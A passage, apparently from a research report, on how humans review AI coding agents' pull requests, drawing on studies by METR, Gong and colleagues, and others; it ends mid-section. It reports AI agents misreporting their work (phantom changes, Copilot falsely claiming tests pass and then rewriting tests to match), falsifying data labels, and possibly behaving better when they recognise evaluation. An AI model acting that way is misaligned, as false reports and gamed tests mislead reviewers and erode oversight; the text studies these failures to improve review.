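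Signatures are more reliable to skim than rationales because they are part of the code, while a rationale is the agent's own account. One developer estimated that agents were wrong about why they had done something 10% of the time, and very confident about it. For large pull requests, another developer asks the agent to trace the code and draw a diagram of how data moves through it. The diagram can show a missing connection, but the agent may leave out a route through the code that it also overlooked when writing the change.

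Readers can also let an explanation replace the code. In the experiment by White and colleagues, some students who had the chatbot skimmed the code or read the chatbot's explanations instead. Students said they compared the explanations with their own reading when the code was complex, but trusted them when it was simple. This is a sensible way to save effort if simple-looking code is usually correct, but the silent defects in the laboratory were all in short functions.

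### Trust where knowledge ends

The developers sometimes approved work they did not feel qualified to judge. One had to trust the agent's use of a library they had never used. Another shipped a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier. That developer read every line and said the code "looked legit", but added, "I'm not a judge of Go".

Reviewers can thus read everything and still only ratify the agent's work. A newcomer to Go can notice that the program crashes, or that a discount applies twice when they try it. They are less likely to notice that the code uses a library in a way that works for one customer but fails when hundreds order at once, because the correct and faulty versions may look equally plausible to them. Bainbridge's plant operators faced the same difficulty. A reviewer who approves the work in this situation is assuming that the agent knows the subject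 well enough to need no checking.

One developer gives the same prompt to two agents and places more confidence in answers that agree. This can catch a mistake that only one of them makes. Suppose each agent gets 10% of tasks wrong. Both will be wrong on 1% of tasks if their mistakes are independent, but on 10% if they fail on the same tasks, in which case asking the second agent adds nothing. Agents that use the same language model, or models trained on similar material, could easily share mistakes, so a colleague who knows Go would give a better second opinion.

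### When a shortcut is reasonable

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as "necessary adaptations" to systems that produce more than a person can follow. Developers have limited time and attention, so they aim for a review that is good enough. The researchers argue that frameworks for human oversight should start from this fact, and that people should discuss which shortcuts are acceptable and which are too risky.

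The two researchers who analysed the interviews at first disagreed about the shortcuts. One considered them risky, and the other saw them as ways of coping. They resolved the disagreement by returning to the participants' motives. Motives can show that developers were not being lazy, but a shortcut taken for good reasons can still miss the same errors as a lazy one.

Whether a shortcut is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a missed error. In a hypothetical case, one change in five is defective and the shortcut catches none of the defects. Reading the code in full takes an extra 30 minutes and catches 40% of them, so it prevents a defect in 8% of changes (0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08). Full reading then saves time on average only if a missed defect would lead to more than 30 / 0.08 = 375 minutes of lost time, or a little over six hours.

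The shortcut is better for a prototype that a developer can repair in ten minutes and will discard next week. In the online shop, a double discount could cost much more than six hours' work before anyone noticed it, so the developer should read the checkout code or at least test the basket. If the shortcut already catches some of the defects, the extra reading will find fewer, so it is worth doing only when each missed defect would cost more.

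Developers rarely know these numbers. They notice the half hour they save each time, but a missed defect may not cause problems until months later, and then for someone else.

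## Maintainers reviewing patches that had passed their tests

Maintainers of open-source projects decide which changes enter the code and look after it from then on, so they often have to deal with defects that review misses. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers to judge patches (proposed code changes) written by AI agents, most of which had already passed automated tests. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human work. This is the strongest evidence so far that a reviewer can find faults that tests miss.

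### What the maintainers saw

The patches came from attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An agent receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and an automated grader runs tests to decide whether the patch works. METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one of Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one of pytest (a testing tool). These three projects account for 95 of the 500 problems.

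The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the grader. The other 31 appear to be failed patches that METR used for a separate check. METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers knew that some of the patches were human-written, but METR did not tell them which.

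The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of the projects from before each problem was fixed. The projects' automated checks no longer ran on these old versions, so the maintainers had no test results or linters. Instead, METR told them that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. Every patch in the main comparison had passed it, so a maintainer who relied on that information would have approved them all. METR mentions no written report from the agents, and the maintainers apparently had to judge the code itself.

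The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and recorded the main reason: the patch did not solve the problem or had bugs (core functionality), it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write proper ones.

### Working out a normalised score

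The maintainers accepted 68% of the 47 human patches, although the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore treated 68% as the best result a patch writer could expect from these reviewers and divided each model's merge rate by it.

On average, the share of patches that maintainers would merge was 34.9 percentage points below the share that passed the grader. After the division, the gap was 24.2 points. Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. For 100 problems, the calculation is:

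| | Patches out of 100 | Result for human patches | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 58 | 100% | 58 / 1.00 = 58 |
| Maintainer would merge | 23 | 68% | 23 / 0.68 ≈ 34 |
| Gap | 35 | | 24 |

Maintainers rejected 35 of the 58 patches that had passed their tests (60%). The adjustment lowers that figure to 24 (41%). METR's "roughly half" lies between the two rates.

The division assumes that maintainers reject sound agent patches as often as they rejected the human patches, and that they never accept an unsound one. If they accepted one unsound patch in ten, only about half of the test-passing patches would be fit to merge, instead of nearly six in ten. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the share of test-passing patches that are unfit to merge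 between 28% and 51%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

### Errors and house style

Only the first two reasons for rejection, a core failure and damage to other code, are errors in the strict sense. Code rejected for the third, poor quality, may be hard to maintain but still do exactly what the user asked. The headline figure combines all three, so the share of test-passing patches in which maintainers found an error must be smaller.

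The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing patches. A larger share of Claude Opus 4's rejected patches had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

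Core failures in patches that passed their tests are silent defects, the kind of defect that the laboratory participants mostly missed. These maintainers found some without running the projects' tests, but METR had no independent list of the defects, so nobody knows how many they overlooked.

A stylistic flaw can also become an error when the code later changes. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark built by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. The task was to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the program's error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if a developer later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each warning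 will go there. The benchmark treats this as a reason to refuse the patch. Refusing it is sensible maintenance, even though the program has no error at the time of review.

METR's earlier *Research Update*, published in August 2025, recorded these categories in more detail. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 problems from two large open-source projects, and METR staff closely read 15 of its patches, one per problem. None was fit to merge as it stood. The staff estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair one.

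Four of the 15 patches had passed the tests that came with the original human solution. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. Only one had a fault in its core functionality, so under the strict definition the readers found an error in one of the four. The estimated repair time for these four was 26 minutes, about a third of the average of 1.3 hours a maintainer had spent on the original problems.

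These readers were not maintainers of the two projects, and they estimated the repair times by comparing each patch with the human solution. METR calls the estimates very rough. The study was also harsher than the later one because it counted missing tests against the agent. Its patches were much longer, with human solutions averaging over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. Four people who know a project well can read 17 lines with care, but their results are little evidence of how they would have handled 500.

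### Disagreement over human patches

Maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had already accepted, but many of those rejections were close. On average, they judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to something they would merge, and they rated about 85% of them at least 80% of the way there. Roughly half of the rejected human patches must therefore have needed only a little more work, and how much polish to demand is partly a matter of taste.

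METR got the 68% by comparing the maintainers' decisions with ones the projects had made long before, perhaps by other people and under other standards. The original reviewers could also discuss a patch with its author before merging it. The figure therefore doesn't directly measure how consistent each maintainer was. To measure that, METR would have had to give the same maintainer the same patch twice.

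Differences between reviewers also affect the comparison between projects. The normalised gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so pytest's larger gap may be due to worse patches from the agents or a stricter maintainer.

Experts in other fields disagree about as much. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

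The maintainers turned away a lot of sound work, but the 31 other patches hint that they were good at stopping defective work. To check whether the grader had failed any valid solutions, METR had maintainers review these patches, which the grader had rejected. The patches covered 27 problems, and the maintainers considered a patch valid for only one of them. If they would approve 1 in 27 defective changes and 68% of correct ones, then in the earlier example of 100 changes with 20 defective, they would approve about 55, of which fewer than one would be defective. The defective share would fall from 20% to a little over 1%, compared with 13% for the laboratory participants, but the maintainers would also send back about 26 correct changes.

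The 1% is probably too favourable. METR did not select the 31 patches at random, and does not say what it told the maintainers about their test results. A defect that makes a test fail may also be easier to see in the code than one that no test catches. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* also warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because they were written to check one particular change. Some of the 31 may have been sound patches that both the grader and the maintainers rejected.

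### Newer models

The models in both METR studies are old. The agents in the 2026 study passed the tests on about 58% of the problems. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% on the full set as of September 2026, and Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores can hardly rise further. Nobody appears to have repeated the maintainers' blind review with patches from 2026 models. Repeating it would be more useful now than the original was, because the tests can no longer show much difference between these models.

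METR's data do not settle whether the gap between merge rates and test scores is widening. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR calls this weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a very large margin of error, when the comparison includes only models that led the field at their release. A writer at the blog Entropic Thoughts reanalysed the figures and concluded that merge rates had not risen at all in the later part of the period, though with only five models in total, that part rests on very few data points. Joel Becker, a METR researcher, drew nearly the opposite lesson. According to The Decoder, he said that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap closes quickly.

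Cognition's FrontierCode is the closest thing to a newer version of the study. More than 20 maintainers set problems from their own projects and wrote down what a patch must do before they would merge it. On the 100 hardest problems, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% in June 2026. The score is weighted, and any patch that breaks an essential requirement gets zero, so 34.3% is not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that hidden tests and the maintainers' criteria decide the score. Language models apply some of those criteria, and no maintainer reads each patch. The benchmark therefore measures how good the agents' code is, but not whether a human reviewer would notice its faults.

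### Two research papers

Kirgis and colleagues had experts review a 2026 model's work, though the work was research rather than patches. They took the central questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing time for experiments, to write a paper answering each one. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper received a 2 (reject) and the other a 1 (strong reject). The reviewers rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5.

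One of the questions was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a prediction model for tables was built for. The agent tested six signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that the model's internals offered no usable signal. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the same question for the original paper, called this "a huge leap". It is an error in the strict sense, because the failure of six signals does not show that every other signal would fail. Both reviews also included complaints about dense, confusing prose, but those are matters of style.

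The agent ran real experiments, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in the logs or code that it had hidden or misrepresented results. A reviewer who only checked the reported numbers against the recorded ones would have found nothing wrong. To reject the paper, a reviewer had to ask whether the experiments could support the conclusion.

The agents had access to AI reviewers, and one of them raised nearly the same objection as a human expert, that six hand-designed statistics could not establish the claim. The agents' own review process never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. But the AI reviews listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats to the text. The final verdict was usually a weak reject, milder than the experts' judgement. The experts differed from the AI reviewers mainly in how much weight they gave each fault.

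Neither result shows that the experts could tell good agent work from bad. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Kirgis and colleagues make this point about the AI reviewers, but it also applies to the human ones. The experts also knew that an agent had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study that reported their verdicts. The researchers acknowledge most of this and argue that the papers were bad enough for the bias not to matter. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol showed many of the same faults, so the failures are less likely to be peculiar to one model.

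### Expertise, time and blind review

METR hid the authors' identities to keep opinions about AI from influencing the decisions. A maintainer might still have recognised a human patch that was already part of the project, or guessed from a patch's style that a model had written it. Recognising the human patches would tend to raise their acceptance rate and so widen the gap. Guessing that a patch came from an agent may have mattered less, as the note about AI use made no detectable difference in the experiment by Butler and colleagues.

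Blind review alone does not help reviewers find errors. The NeurIPS committees that disagreed so often did not know whose papers they were reading either. Kirgis and colleagues argue that conference reviewers often lack experience with a paper's exact subject and have only a few hours to review it. Their own reviewers knew the author was an agent but had spent months on the question, and grading took days. Those months of work probably helped them catch errors more than anonymity would have.

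Neither METR nor Kirgis and colleagues had newcomers review the same work, so neither study measures how much expertise contributed. The two laboratory experiments gave conflicting results on the value of general skill, but maintainers have more specific knowledge. They know which other parts of the project depend on a function and what has gone wrong there before. In METR's study they also reviewed several solutions to the same problem, which could have made faults in the later ones easier to spot. METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

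The maintainers had little to gain from approving a patch. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, and no colleague was waiting for the change. Requesting changes had no consequences for them because the merge was hypothetical, and this may have made them stricter than they are in their own projects. A merge in an ordinary project is weaker evidence that a patch is good. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), 9 of 30 performance fixes that agents had written and maintainers had merged brought no significant gain or made the program slower.

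## When the agent's description claims more than the agent did

An agent that labels a change as a performance fix is claiming that the program now runs faster. If the program actually runs slower, the reviewer often can't tell from reading the code. An ordinary pull request description contains several such claims, and the reviewer needs different evidence to check each one.

### What it takes to expose a false claim

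Suppose the agent at the online shop had written a longer description of its discount fix: "I added input validation for discount codes. All tests pass. The deployment to the test site works." The test site is a private copy of the shop where staff try out changes.

The colleague can check the first claim by reading the diff. If no line examines the code that a customer types in, the claim is false, and she can tell without running anything. The diff is less useful for confirming the claim, because a line that rejects empty codes counts as input validation even if the shop still accepts expired ones.

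A reviewer can't check an agent's claim that "all tests pass" from the diff, because the diff would look the same if the tests had failed or never run. The trajectory may show that the agent had no grounds for the claim, for example if the full test suite stopped because it couldn't reach a database. But if the agent edited the code after its last test run, the trajectory only has results for an older version. The reviewer can find out whether the tests pass by rerunning the whole suite. If they all pass, the claim was true even if the agent had no grounds for it.

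A reviewer also has to run the code to refute the agent's original claim that discount codes now apply once per order, and the run has to use an edited basket, which the existing tests don't cover.

The colleague can't disprove "the deployment works" from the repository, which contains code and settings but not the state of the machine that runs them. The settings could be correct while the test site is down because a password has expired. To find out, the colleague would have to place an order on the site or read its logs. The same applies to claims about a live database, including a false report from an agent that has just deleted data.

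| Claim | Evidence that could refute it | Evidence that could not |
|---|---|---|
| "I added input validation" | The diff | A test suite with no test for invalid codes |
| "All tests pass" | A fresh run of the whole suite | The diff |
| "The deployment works" | An order on the test site, or its logs | The diff and the test suite |

The checks also get harder from the top of the table to the bottom. Reading a diff takes only attention, but a fresh run needs a working test environment, and the reviewer may not have access to the test site.

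### Descriptions that do not match the diff

The largest set of figures concerns claims that a reviewer can disprove by reading the diff. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents in open-source GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. They found a serious mismatch between description and code in 406 of them (1.7%).

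Nobody could read that many pull requests closely, so the researchers calculated a score from 0 to 1 for each:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type.

The scope part measures whether the length of the description fits the amount of changed code. The file-type part checks whether the agent changed the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. The task-type part compares the description's wording with the kind of task, such as a bug fix or a new feature. Pull requests that scored below 0.61 counted as inconsistent.

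Suppose an agent writes that it added tests but changes no test file. If the request gets zero for file types and full marks for everything else, it scores 0.60 and falls just below the threshold. If it gets zero only for scope, it scores 0.70 and passes. The discount fix would probably pass too, because the agent changed both code and test files. The formula does not check whether the code does what the agent claims, so a request that falsely claims to add input validation could easily score well.

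To check the formula, two of the researchers read 600 pull requests and judged their descriptions. About 74% of the requests that the formula flagged were misaligned, and it flagged about 55% of the misaligned ones. Correcting the 1.7% for both errors gives about 2.4%. The true figure could be well above that, because the researchers chose the 600 to cover the whole range of scores rather than mirror the full collection. They also counted partly accurate descriptions as consistent, so the figure leaves out milder exaggeration.

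Gong and colleagues then sorted 432 partly or wholly misaligned descriptions by type. The most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming changes the agent had not made, which they call phantom changes. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained only generic or placeholder text. The study includes no human-written pull requests, so we can't tell from it whether agents describe their work less accurately than people do.

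### Whether the reviewers noticed

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Reviewers may be comparing descriptions with diffs and rejecting pull requests whose descriptions don't match, but the breakdown by agent makes this explanation much less certain.

| Agent | Inconsistent pull requests | Accepted | Accepted among the agent's other pull requests |
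|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Cursor | 31 | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Devin | 11 | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| All five | 406 | 28.3% | 80.0% |
| All except Copilot | 172 | 62% | 82% |

Copilot wrote more than half of the inconsistent requests, and maintainers accepted only 8 of the 234 it wrote. Without Copilot, the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to 20. For Cursor, Devin and Claude Code, the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

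Phantom changes made up 74% of Copilot's faulty descriptions. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff is not empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". This advice suggests that many of the rejected pull requests contained no finished work. A maintainer who closes an empty pull request hasn't necessarily caught a false claim, because there was nothing to merge, regardless of what the agent wrote in the description.

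The association with acceptance persisted after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task, and the number of lines and files changed, so Copilot does not fully explain it. But they could not adjust for whether the code worked. An agent that loses track of a task may write both bad code and an inaccurate description, and a reviewer could reject the code without comparing it with the description.

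The inconsistent requests received slightly fewer comments than the others, an average of 0.37 compared with 0.64, and fewer reviews as well. If reviewers had regularly caught false claims, some would presumably have complained in writing. However, both differences are tiny in statistical terms, and reviewers have no need to comment on an empty request.

Reviewers may also reject work because they can't follow it. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that pull requests rejected for poor design often lacked a rationale for the design, and that some of the rejected solutions may have been sound. A placeholder description could lead to rejection in the same way, even if it contains no false claim.

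Maintainers took an average of 55.8 hours to merge the inconsistent requests they accepted, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. A few very slow merges account for much of this difference. The researchers' breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 merged inconsistent requests, which averaged about 34 hours, so the other three must have averaged more than 800. The same breakdown gives about 13 hours for the consistent requests, so a sizeable difference remains.

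Gong and colleagues describe the extra 40 hours as wasted review effort. But time to merge includes the time a request waits before anyone opens it, so a long time to merge isn't evidence of careful checking.

Maintainers merged 115 inconsistent requests. Some maintainers may have read the diff, found the code good and ignored the description, while others may have believed the description. The merge records look the same in both cases. Someone would have to read the reviewers' comments on the 291 requests they refused to learn how often they caught a false claim, and many of those requests may have no comments.

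### False claims, omitted failures and honest errors

An agent can mislead a reviewer in three ways, and the trajectory helps the reviewer tell them apart. A false claim is one that the trajectory contradicts, such as a claim to have added validation that the agent never added. An omitted failure is a problem that the agent leaves out of its report. For example, it might write "All tests pass" about the 14 tests it ran, without mentioning that the full suite crashed. An honest error is a claim that is wrong even though nothing in the trajectory contradicts it. The agent's claim that discount codes apply once per order was an honest error, because every relevant test it ran had passed.

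The paper on mismatches between descriptions and diffs was published in January 2026, so the agents it studied are at least several months old. Most evidence on newer models comes from the companies that build them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model, gives no rate of misreporting. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a longer document on the model's testing, describes two relevant experiments.

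The coding deception test counts how often a model makes misleading statements in its final response to a coding task, such as falsely claiming that it completed an action, verified its work or still has work running in the background. In the broken search tool test, the model gets a task that would normally need a search, but the search tool does not work. OpenAI counts how often the model does not mention the failure in its final message.

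The results below are for the setting in which the models reason the longest. OpenAI changed the tests slightly before it ran the GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna comparisons, so those results are not strictly comparable with Astra's.

| Older model | Newer model | How many times as often the older model made misleading statements about coding | How many times as often the older model failed to mention the broken search tool |
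|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | nearly 8 | nearly 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | more than 3 | nearly 3 |

These are large improvements, but a reviewer can't judge how suspicious to be from a ratio alone. Falls from 40% to 10% and from 0.4% to 0.1% are both fourfold. Even the underlying rates would not apply directly to everyday work, because OpenAI chose coding tasks that were likely to provoke misleading statements and left out the standard instructions it uses in its own products to discourage them.

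A simulation of OpenAI's internal use of Codex comes closer to ordinary work. The company took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past sessions and had GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each produce a new final turn, including any tool calls. A language model simulated the tools' responses. A monitoring model then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and gave a 1 or 2 to 13.62% of Astra's turns and 19.46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

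Those ratings cover eleven categories of misbehaviour, including exposing data and gaming a test. OpenAI gives overstated confidence and overclaimed success as typical low-severity examples, so misreporting may account for a good part of the 13.62%. The figure for misreporting alone must be lower, unless the monitor missed a lot of it. Many of these misreports would also be minor and might not mislead a reviewer.

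Part of the improvement may also be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI identified misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers, and found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. The monitor could therefore miss any case in which Astra misreports its work without any sign of this in its reasoning. The same doubt applies to the declines in categories associated with deception and concealed uncertainty.

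Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested Astra for deception over three days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld corrections. An agent may therefore repeat a false claim when a reviewer asks whether its report is accurate.

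In 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting, Astra mentioned that it was being evaluated, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Given this level of awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best result of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. The audit score combines many kinds of behaviour, so it doesn't show how often the model misreports its work. Anthropic has added impossible tasks to its alignment testing, and these are a good test of reporting because the only accurate report is that the agent failed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, but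 that rating has little bearing on how often an agent exaggerates its test results.

METR (2026) also tested Opus 5.5 before its release, but its summary is about how much the model could speed up AI research. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment there, so its evaluation is not an independent check on Anthropic's claims about the model's behaviour.

An absolute figure is available second-hand for a slightly older model, Claude Fable 5. The commercial website Digital Applied (2026) quotes Anthropic's system card as giving it a dishonest-summary rate of 4.6% for code, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic presumably designed the test to provoke dishonest summaries, because users would almost certainly have noticed if Sonnet 4.6 had misdescribed two thirds of its everyday work. The comparison suggests a big improvement, but a reviewer of Fable 5's pull requests would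 probably encounter a rate other than 4.6%.

None of these tests is designed to count honest errors. The research agent that Kirgis and colleagues studied reported its real results but drew a conclusion they could not support. Even if an agent never made a false claim or hid a failure, a reviewer would still have to find errors like the double discount.

### Where the reviewer does not look

When a description contains placeholder text, the reviewer can see that something is missing. A well-written false report instead leads the reviewer to believe that parts of the work need no attention.

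Suppose a change has four equally important parts, one of them contains a defect, and the reviewer has time to check two. Without a description, she picks two parts at random and finds the defect half the time. Now suppose the agent writes that it has tested two parts thoroughly, so she checks the other two. She always finds the defect if the agent is right about the parts it describes as tested, but never if the defect is in one of them.

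In this example, a false report is worse than no report, but relying on reports can still make sense overall. If nine reports in ten are accurate, a reviewer who follows them finds 90% of the defects, compared with 50% for one who ignores them. She approves the other 10% because she trusts the false reports that come with them. If only half the reports were accurate, following them would be no better than choosing at random.

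As the improvements that OpenAI and Anthropic describe make false reports rarer, reviewers have better reason to follow the agent's account, so they are less likely to catch the false reports that remain. The total number of missed defects can still fall. A false report could also mislead a review agent that has it in its input.

The quick checks that Gong and colleagues recommend would not help much here. They look for an empty diff, a description too short for the amount of code, and leftover template text. A detailed description of a full-sized change passes all three even if one of its sentences is false.

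Their study compared acceptance rates for requests that also differed in their code, so it did not test whether false descriptions make reviewers miss more defects than no description would. A direct test would give reviewers the same defective change with no description, an accurate one, or one that wrongly presents the defective part as tested, and count how many in each group found the defect.

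Incomplete explanations did harm in Kaufman and Murali's assertion experiment, which supports part of this idea. But those explanations only omitted information, whereas a false report claims that someone has already done the checking. The experiment planned in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* could test the effect of false reports directly if some of the rationales it gives reviewers were wrong about the part that contains the defect.

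## Who reviews agent pull requests, on GitHub and inside one company

An agent's false report can mislead a human reviewer only if someone reviews the pull request, but many agent pull requests never receive a comment from a person. Other agents write most of the comments on agent pull requests. Project records show how common both patterns are because they cover thousands of ordinary changes. But they contain only what people typed or clicked, so an approval after an hour of careful reading looks the same as one after a glance at the title.

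### Reviews by people and by other agents

The fairest comparison comes from projects that receive pull requests from both agents and people. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) compared 9,616 pull requests by agents with 5,574 by people from the same GitHub repositories. They took the data from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests first released in 2025. They counted a pull request as reviewed if a person or a review agent (an AI system that reviews code) left at least one review comment.

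| | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with a recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Of those reviewed: by agents only | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Of those reviewed: by agents and people | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| Of those reviewed: by people only | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| All requests with a comment from a person | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People commented on about 30% of pull requests whether a person or an agent wrote them, so there is no sign here that they ignore agents' work more than one another's. Among pull requests that got a review, those reviewed only by people made up one in four of the ones people wrote, but one in twelve of the ones agents wrote.

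Agents' requests also get more comments in total but fewer from people. Dividing the study's comment totals by the number of requests gives 2.4 comments per agent request and 1.8 per human request. People wrote 0.66 comments per agent request and 0.79 per human request. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human requests, and suggests that reviewers engage more actively with them. If that count includes comments from review agents, the extra comments may not have come from people, and the two results may not conflict.

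About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests are instructions to an agent rather than reviews, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. An instruction such as "fix the refund total" would mean the person had found a fault, while "fix the formatting error" may only pass on an automated warning. Duma and colleagues classify another 66% as human review, but that category includes "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

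The shared repositories are relatively well reviewed. Across all 33,596 agent pull requests in the collection's popular repositories, 38.6% had a recorded review and 15.9% had a comment from a person. Excluding the shared repositories, about 10% had a comment from a person. These figures are minimums for human attention, because a silent approval counts as no review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measures whether anyone other than the author submitted a formal review, which should include silent approvals. Across 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers, the review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traceable AI use than for others. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so it may come from a few people who submit many AI-written requests, while a typical contributor's AI-written code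 gets reviewed about as often as other code.

### When the person who asked also merges

Unless a project requires a second person, the developer who gave the agent a task can merge the result. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) collected 6,819 merged pull requests by four agents, with data up to August 2025. Only 1,501 (22%) had review comments, even counting those by bots. In 6,337 (93%), the developer who assigned the task also merged the code. The researchers left out developers who used agents in more than one repository, so the share may differ for them.

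*On Autopilot?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in pull requests that people and AI produced together. No one but the contributor reviewed or commented on 79.0% of the merged requests. Contributors who owned little of the project's code had their requests merged faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

A developer who merges work they asked for may miss a defect even though they know what they wanted. The laboratory participants who faced silent defects also knew what they wanted, and they handed over the defect in 61% of cases. A second reviewer could think of a test that the developer didn't.

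The project's automated checks can make up for some of this if they run. Cynthia and colleagues compared core developers, the 20% who had contributed most to their project, with the rest. Core developers merged 11.2% of their agents' pull requests without running any checks, and the others merged 19.1% that way. The paper counts a further 16.5% for core developers and 20.0% for the others as merged with failed checks.

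One of their cases shows how a project's checks can expose an agent's false report. A developer asked Copilot to convert a set of tests for a user interface, and the checks failed. Copilot made a change and replied that all tests were now passing, but they still failed. The developer could see this without reading any code, because the project's system had run the tests, and asked Copilot to try again. After two more attempts the tests were still failing, and the developer said so again. Copilot then changed the tests to match how the interface behaved, and the developer accepted the pull request with two integration checks still failing.

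Records can also show whether reviewers changed anything. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read a sample of 717 from 11,048 closed agent requests, also in AIDev. Of the 364 merged requests in the sample, 56 (15.4%) showed explicit reviewer involvement. The agent revised its work after feedback in half of these, and the reviewer added code directly in the rest. Another 79.1% were merged with no visible revision, and the traces for the remaining 5.5% were unclear.

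A rejection is weak evidence that someone found an error. Of the 353 rejected requests, 35.7% had visible signs of a technical failure, such as a failed test or a comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work or nobody following them up. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

These shares suggest that someone visibly found something to correct in roughly 23% of all requests. About 63% of the requests from which the sample came were merged and 37% rejected. Reviewers were involved in 15.4% of the merged ones, and 35.7% of the rejected ones had a technical failure. The estimate includes failures that an automated test found before any person looked. It leaves out corrections that a developer made before opening the pull request, which may partly explain why reviewers were involved in 29 of 49 merged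 Copilot requests but only 1 of 167 from Codex.

Peralta and colleagues call their requests human-reviewed because they removed those without human comments. But this removed only 11% of requests, and they describe some of the rest as closed without comments. The filter apparently removed requests with only bot comments and kept those with no comments at all, so some of the 79.1% may have had no reviewer.

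### One company doubles its output

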